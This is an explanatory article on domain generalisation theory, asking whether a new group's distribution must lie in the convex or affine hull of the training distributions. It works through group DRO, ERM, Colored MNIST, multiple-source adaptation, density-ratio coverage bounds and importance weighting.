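# Must a new group's distribution lie in the convex or affine hull of the training distributions?

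## What a hull of training distributions is

In machine learning and statistics, domain generalisation is the problem of training a predictor on data from several sources, such as hospitals, speakers, countries or styles of picture, so that it also works on a source that supplied none of the data. *Generalizing to Unseen Domains* (Wang, Lan and colleagues, 2021), a survey of the field, gives the example of PACS, an image collection on which a classifier trains on sketches, cartoons and art paintings and then has to label photographs. Standard learning theory does not cover this case because it assumes that training and test data come from the same distribution, so a different assumption is needed. A common one is that the new source's distribution is a weighted average of the training distributions, which means that it lies in their convex hull.

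### Groups and risk

A group is a source of data with its own distribution P(x, y) over inputs x and outcomes y; papers also speak of a domain or an environment. The training groups have distributions P₁, …, Pₘ. A test group, with distribution Q, contributes nothing to training, and the predictor's performance on it is what counts. Scoring a predictor f takes a loss ℓ(f(x), y), a number for how bad the prediction f(x) is when the outcome turns out to be y. The simplest loss is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one. The risk of f on a group is its average loss there:

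R(f; P) = Σ P(x, y) · ℓ(f(x), y),

where the sum runs over all pairs (x, y) and becomes an integral for continuous data. With the 0–1 loss, risk is simply the error rate.

The default training method is empirical risk minimisation (ERM), which chooses the predictor with the lowest average loss on the pooled training data. Pooling discards the group labels. Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) uses them to choose the predictor with the lowest worst-case risk over the training groups.

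In domain adaptation, the learner has unlabelled data from the test group, such as photographs without the names of what they show, while in domain generalisation it has no test data. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2020) argues that a learner without test data can succeed only by assuming that some statistical regularity holds across both training and test groups.

### Mixtures and the two hulls

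Add up the training distributions with weights that sum to 1:

Q = λ₁P₁ + λ₂P₂ + … + λₘPₘ, where λ₁ + λ₂ + … + λₘ = 1.

If no weight is negative, Q is a mixture, and one can sample from it by choosing group i with probability λᵢ and drawing one example from that group. The convex hull of the training distributions is the set of all their mixtures. The affine hull also allows negative weights, and some of its members are not probability distributions because they assign negative probability to some pairs (x, y). With two training groups, the convex hull is the line segment between their distributions, and the affine hull is the whole line through them.

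Papers differ on which distributions they mix to form the hull. *Generalizing to Unseen Domains via Distribution Matching* (Albuquerque, Monteiro and colleagues, 2019) mixes distributions of inputs and treats each group's labelling rule separately. *Negatives-Dominant Contrastive Learning for Generalization in Imbalanced Domains* (2026) mixes joint distributions of inputs and outcomes. The two definitions are equivalent when all groups share one labelling rule P(Y|X), a condition called covariate shift. Otherwise the joint definition is stricter, and the following calculation uses it.

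Put a mixture into the definition of risk and rearrange the sum:

R(f; Q) = Σ [λ₁P₁(x, y) + … + λₘPₘ(x, y)] · ℓ(f(x), y) = λ₁R(f; P₁) + … + λₘR(f; Pₘ).

So risk is linear in the distribution, and a mixture's risk is the same mixture of the groups' risks. If a diagnostic rule errs on 5% of patients in one hospital and 15% in another, it errs on 12% of patients in a population drawn 30% from the first and 70% from the second. This holds for any f, any type of data and weights of either sign, as long as f stays fixed while the distribution changes. The risk of the *best* predictor for each group is not linear, because a different predictor may be best in each. The score must also be an average over examples. Precision, the share of positive predictions that are correct, is a ratio of two averages, so it does not combine across groups in this way.

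ERM trains a predictor to minimize average loss on the pooled training data. That data is a sample from one mixture of the training distributions, weighted by each group's share of the data, so ERM targets a single point in the convex hull.

*Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* (2020) gives a toy example in which x takes three values (0, 1 or 2) and y takes two, so a distribution is a point in six-dimensional space. There are three training groups. Compared with group one, group two has a different distribution of y given x = 2, and group three has x = 0 twice as often, at the expense of x = 1. Weighted sums of the three can reproduce both changes, in any proportion, but they can't change the distribution of y given x = 0, because all three groups share it. A test group that differs there lies outside the affine hull, and so outside the convex hull as well. In general,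 m groups give at most m − 1 directions of variation, however many kinds of input there are. The space of distributions over images is enormous, so both hulls are very thin slices of it.

### Hulls of images and hulls of distributions

"Convex hull of the training data" can also mean the hull of the individual data points, regardless of group. Each image is a list of pixel values, and so a point, and the training images together have a convex hull. Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, call a prediction interpolation when the new point lies inside that hull and extrapolation when it lies outside. They argue that interpolation almost never happens above about 100 dimensions. For points spread evenly over a d-dimensional ball, the chance that a new point falls inside the hull goes to zero as d grows if the sample is smaller than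 about 2^(d/2)/d, which is some 11 trillion points at d = 100. They also tested ImageNet photographs, which a trained network represents in 512 dimensions. When they kept 10 of those dimensions, chosen at random, 90% of test images lay inside the training hull, compared with 26% for 20 dimensions and 1% for 30.

In *Deep Learning Generalization and the Convex Hull of Training Sets*, Yousefzadeh (2021) found that every test image of two standard benchmarks lies outside the hull in pixel space. For the benchmark of small colour photographs, the same was true in a 64-dimensional layer near the output of a trained network. In *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, Bonnasse-Gahot (2022) found instead that most test samples lie inside the hull in the last hidden layer of typical networks. The difference may depend on which networks and layers are examined.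 There is less dispute about accuracy. Balestriero and colleagues conclude that hull membership does not indicate how well a model generalises, and Bonnasse-Gahot found that closeness to the training data tracks accuracy better than hull membership does. The dimensional argument is still used, for instance in *Distributional Extrapolation for Interactions* (2026), as a reason to regard generalisation in high dimension as extrapolation.

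None of this bears on whether a test *group* is a mixture of training groups. For example, the makers of the digit benchmark MNIST shuffled the data so that the training and test sets contain similar mixes of writers, as *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) points out. The test distribution is therefore close to the training distribution, which lies in the hull of training distributions, yet every test image lies outside the hull of the training images.

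A test group's points can also lie inside the hull of the training points while its distribution lies outside the hull of the training distributions. Suppose inputs are single numbers, spread evenly between 0 and 1 in one training group and between 2 and 3 in another. If a test group is spread evenly between 1 and 2, all its points are inside the hull of the training points, but no mixture or affine combination of the two training distributions puts any probability between 1 and 2. A mixture draws each example from one of the original distributions, so an even mixture of photographs and sketches contains some of each but no half-sketched photographs.

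A separate reason to expect new groups to fall outside the hull of old ones is that groups can differ along many attributes, so a handful of them will rarely surround the next. *Risk Extrapolation* includes a version of this argument. It seems right, given how thin the hulls are, but it is a claim about how groups vary, which measurements on images cannot settle.

### Why some link is necessary

Suppose two worlds have identical training groups and the same test inputs, for example scans from a machine that no training hospital owned. Each scan has one of two labels, and the correct label in world B is always the opposite of the one in world A. A learner receives the same data in both worlds, so it produces the same predictor. If that predictor errs on a fraction r of the scans in world A, it errs on 1 − r of them in world B. One of these error rates is at least one half, so in that world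 the predictor does no better than a coin toss. More data from the training groups or a better algorithm would not change this.

Unlabelled scans from the new machine do not help either, because they too are the same in both worlds. Domain adaptation therefore needs its own assumptions, which *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben David, Lu and colleagues, 2010) studied. According to the summary in *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020), the learner's error can exceed one half, with probability above one half, even if the groups share an outcome rule and some available predictor does well on both. A shared outcome rule combined with input distributions that the available predictors can barely tell apart is not enough either.

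Restricting the set of possible rules helps little by itself, as *Hierarchical Domain Generalization* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows. In its setting there are infinitely many inputs, labels are noise-free, and the learner must recover the true yes/no rule exactly. For any set of three or more candidate rules and any training size M, there are M training inputs from which no learner can recover every rule in the set. This is because two of any three yes/no rules must agree on each input, so some pair of rules agrees on infinitely many inputs. If M of those inputs are the training data, the learner cannot tell the pair apart. Exact recovery is a stricter standard than low error, but according to the paper, allowing some error does not by itself remove the difficulty. Whether a restriction on the rules is enough depends on which inputs the learner has seen.

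A guarantee must therefore rest on an assumption about how the test group relates to the training groups. One such assumption is that the test group's distribution lies in a hull of the training distributions. In *How Many Domains Suffice for Domain Generalization?*, Dwork, Hu and Shao (2025) list others from earlier work: that transformations turn one group into another, that density ratios stay below a limit, or that the groups are similar by some measure of distance.

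### Colored MNIST

These conditions are easy to compare on a small task that Arjovsky and colleagues built from MNIST's handwritten digits. They gave digits 0–4 the preliminary label 0 and digits 5–9 the label 1, then flipped a random 25% of the labels to get the final labels, which a model must predict. They then coloured each image red or green. The colour agrees with the final label for 90% of images in one training group, 80% in the other, and 10% in the test group.

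A classifier that uses only the digit's shape errs 25% of the time in every group because of the label noise. One that uses only colour errs 10% and 20% of the time in the two training groups and 90% in the test group. Colour is therefore the better predictor on the training data. The network that Arjovsky and colleagues trained with ERM reached 87.4% accuracy on the training groups and 17.1% on the test group, where guessing gives 50%. The same kind of network trained on greyscale images scored 73.0% on the test group.

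*Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (Kamath, Tangella and colleagues, 2021) reduces the task to two bits, one for shape and one for colour, and codes the labels as +1 and −1. With unlimited data and squared loss, ERM outputs about 0.89 when both bits are +1, and about −0.31 when shape is +1 and colour is −1. The output depends on both bits, but its sign always matches the colour bit, so ERM predicts the wrong label 90% of the time in the test group.

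The groups differ only in how often colour agrees with the label. Each one is a mixture of two extreme distributions, one where colour always agrees and one where it never does, so all of them lie on a line. Mixtures of the training groups have agreement rates between 80% and 90%. The test group's rate is 10%, so it is outside the convex hull. It is still inside the affine hull, with weight −7 on the 90% group and 8 on the 80% group.

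### Three different aims

Theorems about new groups give different kinds of guarantee, which are often confused. A theorem may bound the risk on the test group, give the exact value of that risk, or give the best predictor for the test group. Error rates on Colored MNIST show how these guarantees differ. The table adds a reversed colour rule, which always predicts the label that does not match the colour.

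| Rule | Training group, 90% agreement | Training group, 80% agreement | Equal mixture of the two | Test group, 10% agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 10% | 20% | 15% | 90% |
| Shape | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| Reversed colour | 90% | 80% | 85% | 10% |

Bounding risk is the easiest. A weighted average with no negative weights cannot exceed the largest value being averaged, so on any mixture of the training groups, whatever the weights, a predictor's risk is at most its worst training risk. For the colour rule, that bound is 20%. It no longer applies to a group outside the segment, and at 10% agreement the colour rule's risk is 90%.

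We can calculate a rule's exact risk on a mixture from its risks in the training groups and the mixture weights, because risk is linear in the distribution. Without the weights, we know only that the colour rule's risk on a mixture is between 10% and 20%. The shape rule's risk is 25% in both training groups, so it is 25% on every mixture.

The shape rule is far from the best predictor on the test group, where its risk is exactly 25% and the reversed colour rule errs only 10% of the time. However, no labelled example from the training groups would lead anyone to the reversed rule. If any agreement rate from 0 to 100% is possible, the shape rule does achieve the goal that Arjovsky and colleagues set, the lowest worst-case risk over all the groups one might meet. At 50% agreement, colour carries no information, so no rule can err less than 25% of the time, and the shape rule never does worse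 than that in any group. Yet in each of the task's three groups, some colour rule has a lower risk than the shape rule.

We can also have the best predictor without knowing its risk. If all groups share one outcome rule, and that rule can be learned from the training data wherever the test inputs fall, then predicting from it is optimal on the test group. The error rate still depends on how many hard cases the group contains, which we can't know without test data.

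## New proportions of the training groups

In the simplest case, a new group contains the same kinds of case as the training groups, in different proportions. *Learning Across Heterogeneous Feature Spaces with Group Robustness* (2026) gives a medical example, in which patients are grouped by the combination of tests their doctors ordered. The size of each group in the training data reflects what doctors ordered at the time, and may change with clinical practice. If the sizes change but the distribution of patients within each group does not, next year's patients are a mixture of the training groups, so their distribution lies in the convex hull.

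### The worst mixture is a single group

A mixture's risk is a weighted average of the groups' risks, so it never exceeds the worst of them, and the mixture that puts all its weight on the worst group reaches that value. For any fixed predictor f, then,

max over mixtures Q of R(f; Q) = max over groups i of R(f; Pᵢ).

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, define group DRO as finding the predictor with the lowest worst-case risk over all mixtures of the training groups. Because of the equation, they only have to compare m training risks instead of infinitely many mixtures. Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2021), in *An Online Learning Approach to Interpolation and Extrapolation in Domain Generalization*, conclude from the same fact that the problem is no harder when the test group may be any mixture than when it must be one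 of the training groups. They therefore doubt that this version of the problem captures much about generalising to new groups.

The training algorithm that Sagawa and colleagues propose keeps a weight for each group. At every step it draws an example from one group and multiplies that group's weight by the exponential of the step size times the example's loss. It then rescales the weights to sum to 1 and updates the predictor, scaling the update by the group's weight. Groups on which the predictor does badly therefore count for more. If the loss is convex in the predictor's parameters, the gap between the predictor's worst-case risk and the best achievable one shrinks in proportion to 1/√T over T steps.

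It would be easier to fix the weights in advance, for instance by counting rare groups more heavily. For convex losses, Sagawa and colleagues prove that suitable weights exist, because group DRO's predictor also minimises the average loss on some mixture of the groups. But finding that mixture requires solving the group DRO problem first. For non-convex losses, such as those of neural networks, suitable weights may not exist. Their counterexample has two data points and a single parameter. One value of the parameter keeps the loss on both points at 0.6 or below, but for every weighting of the points, some other value has a lower average loss, even though its loss on one of the points is 1.0.

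### When the guarantee needs the hull

Lying in the hull is enough to guarantee that the test risk does not exceed the worst training risk. Whether it is also necessary depends on how freely the loss may vary. Write g(x, y) = ℓ(f(x), y) for the loss of the predictor f on the pair (x, y), and suppose we know nothing about f and ℓ except that g takes values between 0 and 1. Then the condition is exact:

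The test risk is at most the worst training risk for every such g if and only if Q lies in the convex hull of P₁, …, Pₘ.

The averaging argument proves the "if" part. For the "only if" part, suppose that Q lies outside the hull. The hull of finitely many distributions is closed and convex, so a hyperplane separates it from Q. This means that some bounded function g has a strictly higher average under Q than under any Pᵢ. Adding a constant to g and dividing by a positive number can bring its values between 0 and 1 without changing the order of these averages. The rescaled g is a loss for which the test risk exceeds every training risk.

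How large can the excess be? Write P_λ for the mixture with weights λ, and E for an average under the distribution in its subscript. The largest excess over all g is

max_g [E_Q g − maxᵢ E_Pᵢ g] = max_g min_λ [E_Q g − E_P_λ g] = min_λ max_g [E_Q g − E_P_λ g] = min_λ TV(Q, P_λ).

The first step replaces the worst group with the worst mixture, which has the same risk. The second swaps the order of the maximum and the minimum. A minimax theorem allows this because the bracket is linear in g and in λ, and both range over convex sets. In the last step the mixture is fixed, and the g that maximizes the bracket equals 1 wherever Q gives more probability than the mixture and 0 elsewhere. The resulting difference is the total variation distance TV, the largest gap between the probabilities that two distributions give to any one event.

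The test risk is at most the worst training risk plus the distance from the new group's distribution Q to the nearest mixture of the training distributions, and for some loss it equals this bound.

Colored MNIST is such a case, because its groups differ only in how often a digit's colour agrees with its label. The total variation distance between two groups is the difference between their agreement rates. The test group's rate is 10%, and the nearest mixture of the training groups is the 80% group alone, so the distance to the hull is 0.7. The most damaging loss is the 0–1 loss of the colour rule, which is 1 whenever colour and label disagree. This rule's worst training error is 20% and its test error is 90%, so the gap is 70 percentage points, equal to the distance to the hull.

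Group DRO and ERM both choose the colour rule. Group DRO does so because the rule's worst training error is 20%, compared with 25% for the shape rule. When shape and colour point to different labels, colour is right three times as often as shape in the 90% group. In the 80% group, it is right four times for every three that shape is. No rule based on the two cues can therefore beat colour in either training group or in any mixture of them, which covers every group in the convex hull.

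If a third training group had 70% agreement, the two methods would rely on different features. Predictions from colour would be wrong 30% of the time in that group, so group DRO would switch to shape. With three groups of equal size, the average agreement would be 80%, so ERM would still use colour. Using networks trained on the original two groups, *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* makes the related point that group DRO would favour the network with the lowest worst-group training risk, but good performance on the test group can require higher training risks.

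The exact condition relies on g being arbitrary, so knowing the loss can weaken it. With two labels and the 0–1 loss, for example, g is constrained because a classifier that is wrong about (x, 0) is right about (x, 1). Suppose that some scans are so blurred that either label is equally likely, and that the test group's blurred scans have a kind of blur found in no training group. The test distribution is then outside the hull. But every classifier errs on half the blurred scans, whatever the kind of blur, so if nothing else has changed, its error rate is the same as on a training mixture.

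### The best predictor for a mixture

Even inside the hull, a predictor with bounded risk may not be the best one available. If colour agrees with the label for 90% of examples in one Colored MNIST group and 70% in another, group DRO chooses shape, because shape errs on 25% of examples in each group while colour errs on 30% in the second. But colour would do better on a test group like the first, where it errs on only 10%. The best choice depends on the mixture weights, which group DRO is not given.

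*Domain Adaptation with Multiple Sources* (Mansour, Mohri and Rostamizadeh, 2008) studies how to combine predictors for each group into a good predictor for a mixture of the groups. In speech recognition, for example, the models may still be available when the recordings behind them, which can fill hundreds of gigabytes per model, are not. The learner has a predictor hᵢ for each group, with loss at most ε on that group, and knows how each group's inputs are distributed. In the basic version, all groups share one true labelling function.

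Averaging the predictors with fixed weights can fail badly. Suppose the only inputs are a and b. Group A contains only a, whose correct output is 1, and group B contains only b, whose correct output is 0. The predictor for A always outputs 1 and the predictor for B always outputs 0, so each is perfect on its own group. A fixed average with weight z on A's predictor outputs z for both inputs. On an equal mixture of the groups, its average absolute error is ½(1 − z) + ½z, which is ½ for every z.

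Mansour and colleagues propose weights that change with the input:

h(x) = Σᵢ λᵢPᵢ(x)hᵢ(x) / Σⱼ λⱼPⱼ(x).

The weight on hᵢ is the probability that an input x drawn from the mixture came from group i. In the example, a can only have come from A, so the rule outputs 1 for a, and it outputs 0 for b, with no error. If each hᵢ gives its group's true average outcome at every input, the rule does the same for the mixture, and this is the best possible prediction under squared loss.

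When the mixture weights are known, the guarantee has a short proof. With a convex loss, the loss of a weighted average of predictions is at most the weighted average of their losses. Multiplying both sides by the mixture's density at x cancels the denominator in the prediction weights. Summing over x then shows that the loss on the mixture is at most the λ-weighted average of each predictor's loss on its own group, which is at most ε.

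When the weights are unknown, setting them all equal keeps the loss on any mixture of k groups to at most kε, and for k = 2 the loss can reach 2ε − ε². Mansour and colleagues prove a stronger bound. For any given labelling function and any δ > 0, a single choice of weights z keeps the loss at or below ε + δ on *every* mixture. Their proof first adds a little uniform noise to the densities to keep the rule continuous in z. A fixed-point theorem then shows that some z makes the rule's loss almost equal in all groups. By the known-weights argument, the loss on the mixture with those same weights z is about ε or less. That loss is an average of the nearly equal group losses, so the loss in each group, and therefore on any other mixture, is also about ε or less.

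The weights z depend on the labelling function, which the learner does not know. For losses that obey the triangle inequality, the proved bound rises to about 3ε if one set of weights has to work for all labelling functions that fit the given predictors.

The fixed-point argument shows that good weights exist but gives no way to compute them. *Multiple-Source Adaptation for Regression Problems* (Hoffman, Mohri and Zhang, 2017) gave the first algorithm, for squared loss. It searches for weights that equalize the loss across groups. *Algorithms and Theory for Multiple-Source Adaptation* (Hoffman, Mohri and Zhang, 2018) extended the method to cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers that output probabilities. It also showed that the groups need not share one outcome rule if the combining weights use each group's joint density of inputs and outcomes. Fixed averages do no better under cross-entropy.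 With p groups, each predictor can be perfect on its own group while every fixed average has a loss of at least log p on some mixture.

The experiments used three collections of digit images: photographs of house numbers, MNIST and scanned postal digits. The test sets were these collections and combinations of them, so every test set satisfied the mixture condition. The density-weighted rule averaged 94.7% accuracy, against 84.0% for an equal average of the three predictors. A network trained on all the data together reached 94.6%, so the rule mainly helps when nobody can pool the data. It also needs an estimate of each group's density and some labelled examples to set the weights. The digit experiment used 200 images from each collection for this last step.

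### Mixtures that arrive one after another

Since a single round reduces to a choice among the training groups, Rosenfeld and colleagues study a game with many rounds. In round t the learner picks the predictor's parameters βₜ. An adversary then picks mixture weights λₜ, and the learner pays the risk fₜ(βₜ) on that mixture. After T rounds the learner's regret is

Σₜ fₜ(βₜ) − min_β Σₜ fₜ(β),

the total loss minus the loss of the best single predictor in hindsight. Comparing with the best single predictor keeps the adversary from winning just by choosing hard groups, because a hard group costs that predictor something too.

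The main result assumes that each group's risk is strongly convex, meaning that it curves upward everywhere by at least some fixed amount σ_min, and that its curvature never exceeds σ_max. Under the best play by both sides, the regret after t rounds is then greater than

(g² σ_min / 16 σ_max²) · log t.

The quantity g measures how much the groups disagree. For any parameters the learner picks, the risk of some mixture of the groups has a slope of at least g at those parameters. If one predictor is optimal for every group, g is zero and the bound is trivial.

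Regret of order log t is the best possible rate against an adversary who can only mix a few known groups, and also against one who may choose any strongly convex loss. ERM achieves this rate by choosing, in each round, the parameters that minimise the total risk over all the groups seen so far, so it is optimal for mixtures up to a constant factor. The game becomes much harder if the adversary may use negative weights. A corollary is that after t groups, the next round adds regret of order 1/t, and ERM attains this rate.

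A small example shows where 1/t comes from. Suppose the predictor is a single number, the loss is squared error, and outcomes average 0 in one training group and 1 in the other. Every mixture then has an average outcome between 0 and 1. ERM predicts the mean of the t averages seen so far. If the next mixture's average is a distance d from that prediction, the regret grows by exactly d²/(t + 1). The adversary can always make d at least 1/2, and d cannot exceed 1, so it can always add at least 1/(4(t + 1)) to the regret in a round, but never more than 1/(t + 1). The total over many rounds therefore grows like log t.

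In this example, ERM's risk on the new group is d² above the lowest possible for that group, and d can stay at one half or more forever. The regret grows slowly only because any other fixed number would also have given a high risk on some of the groups. So the theorem does not show that ERM does well on the next group, and a learner who cares only about the worst case in the next round should still use group DRO. The theorem also does not cover neural networks, whose losses are not convex.

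### Group DRO and ERM on real data

All these results concern risks on whole distributions, but training uses samples, and the worst group's sample is often small. Waterbirds, a benchmark that Sagawa and colleagues built by combining photographs of birds with new backgrounds, has four groups, one for each pairing of waterbird or landbird with a water or land background. Only 56 of its 4,795 training images show waterbirds on land. A large network can fit every training image, so its training loss is close to zero in all four groups, and it nearly minimizes both the ERM and group DRO objectives.

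Sagawa and colleagues saw this in 2019. On CelebA, where the task is to predict hair colour from photographs of celebrities and the rare group is blond men, ERM and group DRO both classified nearly all the training images correctly, and both scored 41.1% on the worst group at test time. Stronger regularisation, through a heavy penalty on large parameters or early stopping, kept the networks from fitting all the training images, and the two methods then gave different results. ERM fitted the common groups at the expense of the rare ones, and with the heavy penalty its worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 21.3%, against 84.6% for group DRO. Adding a term to each group's loss that is larger for smaller groups raised group DRO's accuracy to 90.5%.

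They also tuned the penalty and the length of training separately for each method. The resulting worst-group test accuracies include MultiNLI, a task of judging whether one sentence contradicts or follows from another:

| Data | ERM | Equal sampling from each group | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 63.7% | 88.0% | 91.4% |
| CelebA | 47.8% | 83.3% | 88.9% |
| MultiNLI | 66.4% | 64.8% | 77.7% |

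Group DRO's gain came with a loss of one to four points of average accuracy. Sampling equally from each group achieved most of that gain on the two image tasks but did worse than ERM on MultiNLI.

More recent work mostly agrees that group DRO helps the worst group, though simple rebalancing often does as well or better. In *Calibration Beats Robust Training for Worst-Group Coverage*, Octadion, Yudistira and Nakashima (2026) kept a trained network fixed and refitted only its last layer. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 51.0% with ERM and 65.4% with group DRO, and on CelebA it was 41.6% and 75.7%. Training on a subsample with equal groups did almost as well as group DRO, with 63.2% on Waterbirds and 75.3% on CelebA. Another method of refitting the last layer on group-balanced data reached 81.2% and 85.1%. All these figures are lower than published ones, partly because they come from a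 deliberately simple training set-up, so the comparison between methods is more informative than the levels.

The same paper studied models that output a set of possible labels, which should contain the right one 90% of the time. With one threshold for all groups, an ordinary model's sets contained the right label for 89% of all test images in one setting, but for only 51% of the waterbirds on land. A separate threshold for each group raised worst-group coverage to between 86% and 88% on average, almost regardless of the training method. Coverage is an average over examples, so a level reached in every group is also reached on any mixture of them. Separate thresholds mattered far more than group DRO for this kind of robustness to new proportions.

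*Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) used much smaller samples. Most of its data sets had 800 training images, with 8 in each of the rarest groups. Group DRO outperformed ERM on most data sets, but methods that use explanations of the network's decisions generally did better. The validation sets held only two images from each of the rarest groups, so measured accuracy on each could only be 0%, 50% or 100%. This made it hard to choose settings that group DRO depends on, such as regularisation strength.

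*Breaking Spurious Correlations via Generative Randomization and Cross-Variant Self-Supervised Learning* (2026) describes group DRO as very sensitive to its random starting point and to noisy examples from small groups early in training. To reduce this sensitivity, the paper gives all groups equal weight for the first part of training before letting the weights change.

ERM can also fail the worst group on non-image data. *Group Distributionally Robust Machine Learning under Group Level Distributional Uncertainty* (2025) trained income predictors on data with equal numbers at each level of education and tested them on the original proportions. ERM's accuracy was 55% on average and 8% in the worst group. A form of DRO that ignores the groups had worst-group accuracy near zero.

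Delzer and Bender also mention reports that ERM matches specialised methods, but these often come from a different kind of test. The benchmark in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* holds out a whole group, such as all the photographs, and that group need not be a mixture of the training groups.

*Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* (2026) proves that group DRO on all groups but one can have a higher risk on the missing group than ERM on the whole population. ERM has the lowest average risk over the whole population, so a predictor that does better than ERM on the other groups must do worse on the missing one.

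The distribution within a group can also shift. *Learning the Robustness Mechanism with Bilevel Optimization* (2026) points out that group DRO overlooks such shifts because it treats each group's distribution as fixed. If the waterbirds on land in the test data are of different species from those in training, the test group can be outside the hull even when the proportions of the four groups are unchanged. By the exact condition, some loss then has a higher risk on the test group than on any training group.

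## Test groups covered by the training data but not mixtures of it

A group can lie outside the convex hull even though the training data contains every kind of case found in it. For example, if one in ten of the waterbirds on land in the Waterbirds training set were gulls, no mixture of the four training groups would match a test group made up only of gulls on land. Low training error would still limit a predictor's error on that group, because the training data includes such gulls.

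### The coverage constant

Take a mixture P_λ of the training distributions. The coverage constant C is the largest value that the ratio Q(x, y)/P_λ(x, y) reaches over all pairs, so Q is at most C times P_λ everywhere. If the loss is never negative, then

R(f; Q) = Σ Q(x, y) · ℓ(f(x), y) ≤ C · Σ P_λ(x, y) · ℓ(f(x), y) = C · R(f; P_λ).

In the gull example, C is 10 relative to the group of waterbirds on land. A classifier that misclassifies 1% of that group therefore misclassifies at most 10% of the gulls, and it reaches 10% only if all its errors in that group are on gulls.

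C cannot be less than 1, because both distributions sum to 1. If C equals 1, Q never exceeds P_λ, and since their totals match, they must be identical. So C = 1 means that Q lies in the convex hull of the training distributions.

On Colored MNIST, colour disagrees with the label for 90% of test images and 20% of images in the 80% group, a ratio of 4.5. Where colour and label agree, the ratio is 10/80, so C = 4.5. No other mixture of the training groups gives a smaller constant, because colour disagrees with the label less often in all of them. The bound on the colour rule's test error is 4.5 × 20% = 90%, which equals its actual test error because the rule errs only where colour and label disagree, and the ratio is highest there. For the shape rule, the bound is 4.5 × 25% = 112.5%, which is uninformative because it exceeds 100%, although the rule's actual test error is 25%.

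The constant can easily be too large to be useful. If test images differ from training images in 50 independent features, and the ratio for each feature reaches 1.5, then C is 1.5⁵⁰, or about 640 million. For two normal distributions with the same spread but different means, the ratio has no upper limit. Even its average over the test group is exp(d²) when the means are d standard deviations apart, or about 8,100 for d = 3. Kalavasis, Zadik and Zampetakis (2024), in *Transfer Learning Beyond Bounded Density Ratios*, point to this exponential growth as a reason to look for other conditions.

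One remedy is to treat separately the part of the test group that the training data covers badly. For a loss between 0 and 1 and any threshold t, the test risk is at most t times the mixture's risk, plus the share of the test group where the ratio of test to mixture probability exceeds t. *Statistical Learning under Heterogeneous Distribution Shift* (2023) uses a similar bound with larger constants. In one of its examples, the training data is spread evenly over n values and the test group is spread evenly over those values and one more, so the ratio is infinite at the extra value. With n = 99, the simpler bound above still keeps the test risk to at most 0.99 times the training risk plus one percentage point.

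### Covering only the inputs

Under covariate shift, the training groups and the test group share the same P(y|x), which cancels in the ratio, so C is the largest value of Q(x)/P_λ(x). The training data then only has to cover the test group's inputs.

Suppose one training group's inputs are uniform on [0, 1], another's are uniform on [1, 2], and the test group's are uniform on [0.5, 0.6]. Any weighted sum of the two training distributions has constant density on [0, 1], so the test group is outside even the affine hull. The test density is 10 and the equal mixture's density is 0.5, so their ratio is C = 20. If a predictor errs on 0.1% of the training mixture, it errs on at most 2% of the test group. The additive bound, which adds the distance to the hull to the worst training risk, is almost useless here because that distance is 0.9.

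Outside the range of the training inputs, the constant is infinite. Arjovsky and colleagues remark that without prior knowledge there is no reason to expect a predictor to work there. *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?* (Aguilar, Hoelscher and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with sin(x) and a degree-nine polynomial that approximates it. Between −π and π the two differ by about 1% at most, but at 3π the sine is 0 and the polynomial is almost 800. Noise makes them harder to tell apart. If two rules differ by a tenth of the noise's standard deviation on the training range, no method can guarantee better than a 69% chance of picking the right one from 100 examples.

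Aguilar and colleagues trained a network on sin(x) between −π and π. Its relative error was 0.3% on that range and 156% between π and 3π. When the same network received (sin x, cos x) instead of x, its error outside the training range was also 0.3%. In these coordinates, the new inputs fall on the same circle as the old ones, so the training data covers them. Whether a group is covered thus depends on the representation, and choosing this one required knowing that the rule was periodic.

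Knowing the form of the outcome rule can also replace coverage. If the true rule and the predictor are both straight lines, the mean squared error on [0, 2] is at most about 7.5 times the error on [0, 1], even though half of the wider range has no training data. Kalavasis and colleagues prove a general version for polynomials of low degree. Their bound uses the largest value of the *inverse* ratio P/Q and holds for any test distribution whose log-density is concave, such as a normal or uniform one. In their experiment, the training inputs covered a small rectangle and the true rule was a product of sines. A polynomial of degree 20 stayed close to the rule on much of the area outside the rectangle, while a six-layer neural network failed there.

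### Importance weighting

A learner with unlabelled inputs from the test group can estimate the ratio w(x) = Q(x)/P(x), where Q is the distribution of the test inputs and P is the distribution of the pooled training inputs. Importance weighting multiplies each training example's loss by w(x) before averaging. Under covariate shift, the weighted average is an unbiased estimate of the test risk, since Σ P(x)w(x) · loss = Σ Q(x) · loss.

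Weighting reduces the effective sample size. In the example with the interval [0.5, 0.6], the weight is 20 inside the interval and 0 outside it, so 1,000 training examples shrink to about 50. Whether weighting is still worthwhile depends on the model class. If the true rule is y = x², the best straight line for the whole range [0, 2] is too high by 0.08 to 0.17 on the test interval, however much data there is. Weighting gives a line that fits the interval to within 0.002. But if the class includes quadratic functions, the unweighted fit converges to the true rule and uses all 1,000 examples.

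Ge, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift*, prove this in general. Maximum likelihood is ERM with the negative log-probability of the outcome as the loss. If a model with a fixed number of parameters contains the shared outcome rule, then with n training examples, enough of them, the test risk of unweighted maximum likelihood exceeds the lowest possible risk by an amount of order

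Tr(I_T · I_S⁻¹)/n.

When the model is correctly specified and the groups differ only in their input distributions, the excess risk of maximum likelihood is roughly proportional to the trace of I_S⁻¹ I_T. Here I_S and I_T are the Fisher information matrices of the training and test groups, which measure how strongly each group's data pins down the parameters. No algorithm can do better by more than a constant factor, apart from a logarithmic term, and the density ratio between the groups can be unbounded. For linear regression with d standard normal inputs, moving the test group's mean a distance a away makes the trace d + a². With d = 10 and a = 3, the trace rises from 10 to 19, so the excess risk roughly doubles, although the density ratio averages about 8,100 over the test group.

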